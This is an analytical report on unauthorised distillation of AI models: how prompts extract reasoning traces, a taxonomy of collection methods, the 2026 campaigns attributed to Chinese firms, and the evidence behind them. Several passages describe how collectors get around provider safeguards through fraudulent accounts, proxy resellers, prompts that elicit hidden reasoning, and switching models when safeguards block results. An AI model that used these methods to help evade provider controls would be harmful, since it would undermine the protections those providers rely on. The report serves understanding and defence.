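# Output theft as a form of cyberattack: how AI providers classify and respond to bulk extraction of model behaviour

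## What output extraction is and how it differs from stealing a model

Output extraction means collecting an AI model's answers in bulk to train another model. It relies on a standard technique called distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, saves its answers, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar text. Companies routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about customers who distil someone else's model without permission, often through hundreds or thousands of accounts, and then compete with the company that built it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell access to the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, treat this as a breach of their terms of service. Since February 2026 they have also publicly described it as a security threat.

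Collectors mostly work through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive answers. They don't need to know anything about the model's internals.

### What a student gets from the answers

Take a single exchange. A prompt asks how long a train journey lasts, and the teacher works it out and replies. The collector's software saves the result as one record:

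```
{"prompt": "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:55. How long is the journey?",
 "reasoning": "14:10 to 16:10 is two hours. 16:10 to 16:55 is 45 minutes.",
 "answer": "2 hours 45 minutes"}
```

Many thousands of such records make a training set. The most direct use for it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student adjusts its parameters until the teacher's answer becomes more probable. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training lowers the quantity

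$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

which is large whenever the student gave a low probability to what the teacher actually wrote. The teacher's parameters appear nowhere in the formula. The text is enough.

The middle field of the record, the reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, explain that traces are especially useful training data because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show users a summary instead of the raw trace, at least for some models. Collectors respond by trying to get the reasoning into the visible answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to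 imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. The resulting reconstruction may differ from the hidden trace, but it can still serve as training text.

Extraction can also support reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A developer needs a supply of problems and a reliable scorer, and a stronger model can provide both. Anthropic reports that some collectors wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that almost anything can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language, with every interconnected feature intact, takes a highly capable model. A developer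 without such a model can send the student's attempts to the teacher and use the grades as rewards. The student may then receive only scores from the teacher and none of its text.

A teacher can also clean the developer's existing data by picking out duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors. This helps even in pre-training, the first and largest phase, when a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. CNAS argues that the gains compound, because a student improved by fine-tuning can solve more problems during reinforcement learning and so learns from harder examples. Its developer can then feed the results into the next round of pre-training.

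The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the fullest public taxonomy of methods, sorted by what collectors ask for. In "chain-of-thought exfiltration", the collector asks for the reasoning directly, for instance by building triplets of prompt, answer and reasoning from an image or a PDF. In "critiquing", the collector asks the teacher to improve a draft chain of reasoning and infers from the corrections how the teacher structures a problem. In "autograding", the collector asks for a grade and a full explanation of it, including the criteria, how the model spots errors and how it weighs one factor against another. "Synthetic data generation" is the plain collection of prompts and answers. In "prompt generation for reinforcement learning", the teacher and student answer the same prompts, a discriminator model learns to tell their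 answers apart, and the student is rewarded for answers that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, collectors use these methods to target mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, the interpretation of images and diagrams, and general reasoning. It adds that each method also has innocent uses. A university that asks a model to mark essays and justify the marks sends much the same prompt as a collector who wants grading data.

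### Extraction and the theft of weights

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that to steal a leading model, an attacker has to reach that file, which is probably several terabytes, and get it out of the company's systems. An attacker who succeeds has the whole model and can run it, modify it and build on it without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it.

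Extraction yields less than stealing a model. Toner maintains that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but cannot capture a whole model. The collector still needs a base model, engineers and computing power, and ends up with a different model that has some of the teacher's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that how many it gains depends partly on how many answers the collector can get and how much computing power is available to train on them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

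The methods also differ. Stealing trade secrets used to require an intrusion, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that when a company offers its model as a service, thieves can attempt to clone some of its abilities through "legitimate API access". They may even pay for every answer. A provider can guard its weights with access controls and insider-threat programmes, but it has to release its answers because they are the product. Google Threat Intelligence Group also acknowledges that extraction does not typically threaten the service's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which security engineers usually use to define harm, and other customers notice nothing.

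Output extraction and weight theft both leave the provider with its original model, but in both cases it loses exclusivity. They differ in how the taker gets access and how much they obtain, though these differences are not always clear. Anthropic says the campaigns it found used fraudulent accounts, so even paid access can be obtained dishonestly. And a prompt that extracts a hidden reasoning trace obtains something the provider had decided not to sell.

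For comparison, Toner lists examples of conventional theft from AI companies, which did not require querying a model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage after he systematically removed confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

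### A short history

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, published by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean in 2015, described a method that Toner says was designed for image and speech recognition. A small student model learned from all the probabilities a larger teacher model assigned, instead of from a single correct label. Suppose a teacher scores a photograph as 80% husky, 19% wolf and 1% cat. The student can learn from those figures that huskies look like wolves, which it could not learn from the label "husky" alone.

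A year later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied copying as a security problem in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which covered models that outsiders could query but not inspect.

By 2023, Rohan Taori and colleagues, among others, were fine-tuning student models on text written by a stronger language model, and this became the usual form of distillation for language models. Providers at first commonly returned the probabilities of individual tokens along with the text. Libon and colleagues point out that many later restricted these probabilities because of the extraction risk. A collector today therefore tends to get less information from each token than the 2015 method assumed, which is partly why volume and reasoning traces matter so much.

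### Distillation with and without permission

The Frontier Model Forum separates authorised distillation from what it calls adversarial distillation. It defines the authorised kind as distillation done within one company, or under a permissive licence for an open model. These developers have direct access to the teacher model, so they can train on its internal activations and probabilities as well as its text.

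For example, Toner notes that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, and the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Providers also sell distillation to customers. OpenAI offers businesses tools for distilling its models into custom versions, and Google Cloud offers distillation services. These customer services fall outside the Forum's wording, but the provider has clearly agreed to them. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models, has a setting that limits a request to models whose developers allow distillation.

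Unauthorised distillation is distillation without the provider's permission. The Frontier Model Forum says the adversarial form often involves covert or indirect access, the use of outputs alone, and a breach of the terms of use. The Forum's main worry is that a student model will acquire a teacher model's abilities without its safety measures. Whether that happens depends on what the student's developer does next as well as on where the data came from.

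Academic work is hard to classify. Researchers routinely distil commercial models, and Toner says the field largely accepts this so long as they are not building a commercial competitor. But Google Threat Intelligence Group says it has disrupted extraction by researchers as well as companies, and Google's terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission. A doctoral student who fine-tunes a small model on Gemini's answers could therefore breach those terms even if colleagues consider the work acceptable.

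### The names in use

There is no agreed name for unauthorised distillation. Google's threat analysts use "model extraction attack" and "distillation attack" as synonyms, and Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) also calls it "a type of corporate espionage". In a memo reported by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of trying to "free-ride" on American work. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the term "model extraction attacks". The harshest adjective in an official document is "malicious", which appears in a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The same agencies call distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique.

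| Name | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| Distillation attack | Anthropic; Google Threat Intelligence Group; Libon and colleagues |
| Model extraction attack | Google Threat Intelligence Group; the House bill |
| Adversarial distillation | Frontier Model Forum; CNAS; Toner |
| Illicit distillation | Anthropic |
| Malicious or industrial-scale distillation | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Corporate espionage | Google |
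| Free-riding | OpenAI, as reported by the Taipei Times |

Writers often use these terms interchangeably, but their definitions differ. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines an extraction attack as systematically probing a model through legitimate access in order to train a new one. CNAS requires the access to be unauthorised and the resulting model to serve a foreign adversary or a company under that adversary's jurisdiction. A Californian start-up that quietly trained a model on Gemini's answers would meet Google's definition but not CNAS's. Comparing figures from different organisations therefore requires checking which definition each one used.

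### From contract terms to security bulletins

The public dispute dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. A provider had to base its complaint on its contract with the customer, and in April 2026 Toner still described the finding common to all three companies as a contractual violation.

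On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent its memo about DeepSeek to the House select committee on China. Google published its own findings the same day in a quarterly bulletin from its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks government-backed hackers. The bulletin covers extraction before North Korean phishing and new malware, although the group had seen no direct attacks on frontier models from the state-backed hackers it follows. The extraction came from private companies and researchers around the world, none of whom Google named. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extraction, and the Frontier Model Forum issued its brief the same day.

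On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require assessments of extraction, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. The next day, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, the White House attributed "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to foreign entities based mainly in China and promised to share information with AI companies. Commentators at Lawfare liked the speed of the response but were "underwhelmed" by the measures.

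Anthropic released a policy paper on the subject in May, during President Trump's trip to China. Sokhansanj (2026) mentions it in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* as one of several signals of alarm, and asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. The president had already signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, in June, ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

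On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and said that distillation formed the core of these companies' AI development. This claim went well beyond Toner's finding in April that public information left distillation's importance unclear. The advisory still mentions breach of the terms of use, but as one item among others, such as evading safeguards and concealing where requests come from. The agencies advised American AI companies to look for anomalous prompts, accounts and networks, to share intelligence with cloud platforms and one another, and to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect that a customer is collecting them.

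## The recorded campaigns and the evidence for who ran them

Between February and September 2026, AI providers and the US government accused eight Chinese companies by name of unauthorised distillation. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and count exchanges, each of which is one request to a model plus its reply. The figures cover campaigns, which are sustained and coordinated collection, usually through many accounts.

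### The February disclosures

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a case in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to get its full reasoning traces. The sender told the model to keep its "thinking content" in the language of the user's question. The prompts covered so many kinds of task that Google's analysts thought the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the prompts as they arrived and protected the traces. It did not say who sent them.

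According to Just Security, OpenAI said in a 12 February memo to Congress that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs.

Eleven days later Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000. It used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, and others to get "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these versions to teach its own models to steer conversations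 away from banned subjects.

### The two Alibaba figures

On 10 June, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters saw the letter, and its story, carried by AsiaOne as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), quotes Anthropic calling the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

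Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, five times the number from three months earlier. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Each request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before it answered. Anthropic says Alibaba turned the results into fine-tuning data for versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

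The two totals can't be added together, because both cover the five weeks from 1 May to 5 June. Anthropic's September text does not mention the June letter or explain the difference. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, which is below the reported peak. It would also mean that Alibaba's traffic more than doubled after Anthropic had identified the campaign and told two senators about it. Alternatively, the June figure may have been too low because Anthropic had missed some earlier Alibaba traffic that it later found in its records. Both explanations could be partly true.

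The account numbers are inconclusive because Anthropic describes two pools of accounts in September but gives the size of only the first, nearly 5,000. When it banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

### The other companies in the September report

Anthropic's September report covers seven companies, including the three from February.

| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
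|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | None named | Not stated | Over 100,000 prompts | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | As above |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
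| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
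| Anthropic, September | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The campaigns' totals are a poor way to rank them because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took two weeks, or about 860,000 a day, while Moonshot's larger total took three months, or about 250,000 a day.

Exchange counts can also combine different kinds of use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. So part of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges came from this relaying and may never have become training data.

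Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, but saved their sessions and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. The Xiaomi traffic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people in at least a dozen languages. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of one targeted person.

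Zhipu, which trades as Z.AI outside China, used Claude mostly to clean material it had already collected. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning previously captured from Claude. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu also tried to collect answers to hacking exercises from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. When Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results, Zhipu switched to another American company's leading model, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader.

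### How collectors obtain access

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. So a developer in China needs a false identity or an intermediary to use Claude, whether to extract training data or to fix a bug.

The direct way to get access is to open accounts under false pretences. In February Anthropic said that collectors most often exploited its arrangements for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and that it had tightened verification for all three. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. A subscriber typically pays a flat fee, while an API customer pays by the token, so a team sharing a subscription pays less per answer as it sends more queries.

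Collectors also reach models through cloud platforms, which resell access alongside computing power, and through routing services, which pass requests from many customers to many models. Many ordinary software companies use both. The three agencies call the routing services "aggregators" and say these services automatically obscure information about the user. When a collector spreads requests across a provider's API, two cloud platforms and a routing service, no single company, including the provider, sees the whole campaign. The agencies add that some collectors automatically switch routes when a provider blocks them.

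Proxy resellers are intermediaries that resell access to a model and hide the real user. Chinese and US government sources call them "transfer stations". Anthropic says they open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. When a reseller uses a stolen key, the bill goes to the key's owner. One network Anthropic found in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic calls such a network a "hydra cluster" because a new account replaces each one the company bans.

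Most of what is known about the proxy trade comes from providers investigating abuse, which probably makes it look more uniformly sinister than it is. Its customers are varied. Anthropic's September report describes a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A studio that ran fake dating apps also bought its access from Chinese resellers.

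Because every request passes through their servers, resellers can also save the conversations and sell them, often without the users' knowledge. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts from outside vendors. A company can buy transcripts without sending the provider any requests for them, so it may have no account for the provider to find or ban.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. That is a reasonable guess, but a reseller might also offer only American models because customers in China can't easily buy them elsewhere.

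### From a group of accounts to a company's name

Attribution means assigning a campaign to a named organisation with a stated degree of confidence. An investigator first has to show that the accounts form an account cluster, meaning that one operator runs them all so that banning one does not stop the traffic. The evidence consists of indicators, which are technical signs that an analyst can search for or share. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts with identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A repeated prompt can also be an indicator. Alibaba's fixed instruction, for example, would have made its traffic easy to recognise after it moved to a second pool of accounts.

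None of this identifies the operator. Five hundred accounts that share a payment card might belong to an AI lab, a reseller or a gang of card thieves. To put a name to the three February campaigns, Anthropic used several further kinds of evidence:

- **IP addresses.** These are the network addresses from which requests arrive. If a cluster's requests come from an address that a company is known to use, that points to the company. A careful collector works through a proxy, and then the address belongs to the reseller.
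- **Request metadata.** This is the information that travels with a request apart from the prompt itself. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **Timing.** Anthropic compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.
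- **Other companies' observations.** In some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms.

A metadata match to a named employee is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, if it is accurate, but Anthropic has not said which pieces of information matched. The match also identifies only a person, and an engineer may use Claude through a proxy without the employer's knowledge. That could conceivably explain at least some of the traffic in a campaign of 150,000 exchanges, but not 3 million exchanges a day.

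Timing is much weaker evidence, because any software company that builds on Claude may switch to a new version on the day it comes out. Anthropic's case against Xiaomi includes a similar argument. Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, then extended the trial, and the bulk of its requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have designed the trial to gather conversations for replay, but hedges the claim because companies run free trials for many reasons.

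By September, the accused companies' use of Claude as a programming assistant had become another important source of evidence, though Anthropic does not list it as a method. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor its training runs, and that Alibaba had Claude help with its internal infrastructure. It also reports that Zhipu's employees abandoned Fable because they judged the safeguards on other models to be weaker. Details like these probably come from the conversations themselves and would be hard to explain away.

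They also help fill a gap in the other evidence. A provider's logs show that someone collected answers, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Showing that particular exchanges trained a particular model takes further evidence, such as training code that passed through Claude. Anthropic says only that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs in training. It makes the claim about Alibaba's Qwen models without that qualification, but does not explain how it knows. Nor does it explain the basis for its account of how DeepSeek's servers chose which customers to relay, a process that took place on DeepSeek's side.

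Shared resellers make each company's total especially hard to establish. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Any one company's total therefore depends on attributing each request in a shared pool to the right company, and Anthropic has not published its method or an error range.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. In its September report, Anthropic published domain names, a network address and app package names for the dating-app network, all of which any security researcher could look up. It published no such list for the distillation cases in the same report. Anthropic also does not name MiniMax's shell company, which would be one of the easier claims to test.

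Anthropic has decent reasons to withhold evidence. Logs contain other customers' data, and a collector who learns which signs gave the campaign away will change them. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. These interests don't make the findings false, but they make outside review more important, and no outside auditor has reported on the logs.

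Agreement among the accusers somewhat strengthens the case for who ran the campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic each accused DeepSeek based on their own records. Five of the six companies that the US agencies named in September also appear in Anthropic's report of that month. The agencies' list also includes StepFun, and Anthropic's also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may have got their information from the providers, and if so, the overlap is not independent confirmation.

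### Testing the joint advisory

The most authoritative public accusation is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled data and capabilities from twelve American models to train R1 and V3. V3 is DeepSeek's general-purpose model, from which it built the reasoning model R1. Both models' release dates are public, so anyone can check the agencies' timeline against them.

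| Month | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | V3-0324, an update of V3 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1-0528, an update of R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
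| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

OpenAI has not used the names in the remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, or the first may refer to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024.

At least nine of the twelve models came out after R1, so they can't have helped to train the original R1 or V3. The older models are an odd fit with the agencies' claim that DeepSeek was after reasoning capabilities, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models. The list also leaves out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which appeared in preview in September 2024 and would have been the obvious target.

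A more generous reading is that "R1 and V3" covers the later updates, which would make several entries possible. R1-0528 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and V3.1 on Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The dates would still be wrong, because Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, all later than mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, so only V3.2, released in December, could plausibly have drawn on that model.

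The most likely explanation is careless drafting. Someone may have merged a list of every American model that DeepSeek queried over a year or more with an older claim about R1. The underlying accusation could still be true, and what Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw in 2024 gives it some separate support. But the printed list is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained the version of R1 released in January 2025.

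The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, where DeepSeek says that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Only distilled data from models available before the end of 2024 could have added to the cost of training V3.

The agencies' entry for Moonshot lists 18 items. *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) counts them as 18 different models, but there are fewer. "Nano Banana" is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is listed separately, and "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode switched on. The list also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024 and the agencies date Moonshot's campaign from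 mid-2025.

The strangest item is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train another model on its output, without an OpenAI account or a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of authorised distillation covers this case. Moonshot may well have used GPT-oss-20b, but doing so would have broken no access restriction. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed the American models Moonshot used without asking which uses were unauthorised.

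The MiniMax entry contains another mismatch. The agencies say the company improved its M2 model in late 2025 with outputs from several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Perhaps the agencies meant a December update to M2, which could have used Gemini 3 Pro's outputs.

Other claims in the advisory are more specific, and nothing public contradicts them. The agencies say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. They also date Alibaba's distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, some months before the period Anthropic's figures cover.

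### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The most contested accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. On 22 July, Kratsios, of the White House, wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between access methods. Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

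Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and sarcastically concluded that Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute who co-founded the start-up Snorkel AI, made a similar point, saying it would be almost impossible to train a model as strong as K3 on Fable 5 so quickly (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

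The 15-day figure is probably too low. eWeek reports that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June, so some people must have had access before then, at least 33 days before K3 appeared. Moonshot could also have had K3 nearly finished and added Fable's answers in the last stage of fine-tuning, for which a few weeks may be enough. Xia's argument is a good one against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but it is weaker against the agencies' later claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data in training.

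Anthropic's own report is a bigger problem for that claim. It covers activity up to August 2026, and Anthropic says that only one distillation case in it involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. Zhipu is the only company it describes as targeting Fable. In the section on Moonshot, Anthropic says that the vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus, an older line of models, and does not mention Fable. The government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, and Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, but Anthropic has not publicly supported the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable.

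Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers outside the government complained about the lack of evidence at the time, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources that went into it.

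### Replies from China

Few published replies engage with the details as Xia's did. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's April memorandum "pure slander". Beijing has rejected the accusations as baseless and called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying".

Alibaba did not respond when the state-run Global Times asked about the June letter. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also named less than three months later. Tian said that distillation is a common way of compressing models and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The first point is true, but it does not address the fake accounts.

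### What Chinese documents show

Reuters instead examined what Chinese developers had written themselves. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for a November 2026 story, which AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies building software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the data.

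Some of the papers describe the process in detail. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

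This evidence has a great advantage over the providers' reports because the researchers described their own work in public. The Alibaba paper shows that the company has trained Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. But the papers document small projects with named teacher models and nowhere near 151 million exchanges, and researchers who publish their methods are hardly running a covert campaign. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, because an American model answers a hard question once and the team can keep using the answer.

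The agencies had said that the companies probably acted with Beijing's knowledge. Reuters found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

Reuters also reported that, at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of outputs from American models could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique. A US official said the Chinese side was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments. The same official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside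 engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

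## Deciding whether extraction is a security incident

A provider that finds one of these campaigns has to decide who should handle it. An account manager or a lawyer can write to a customer who has broken a contract. A security incident goes to a response team, which preserves the logs, looks for related accounts and may warn other companies the same day. The decision also affects who else gets involved, since government cyber agencies and the groups in which companies exchange threat data mostly deal with incidents rather than contract disputes.

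### The usual test

Security engineers usually ask whether an event harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability. An intruder who copies a hospital's patient records breaches confidentiality, because someone unauthorised has seen them. Changing a patient's blood type in the records breaches integrity, and locking the records so that doctors can't open them breaches availability.

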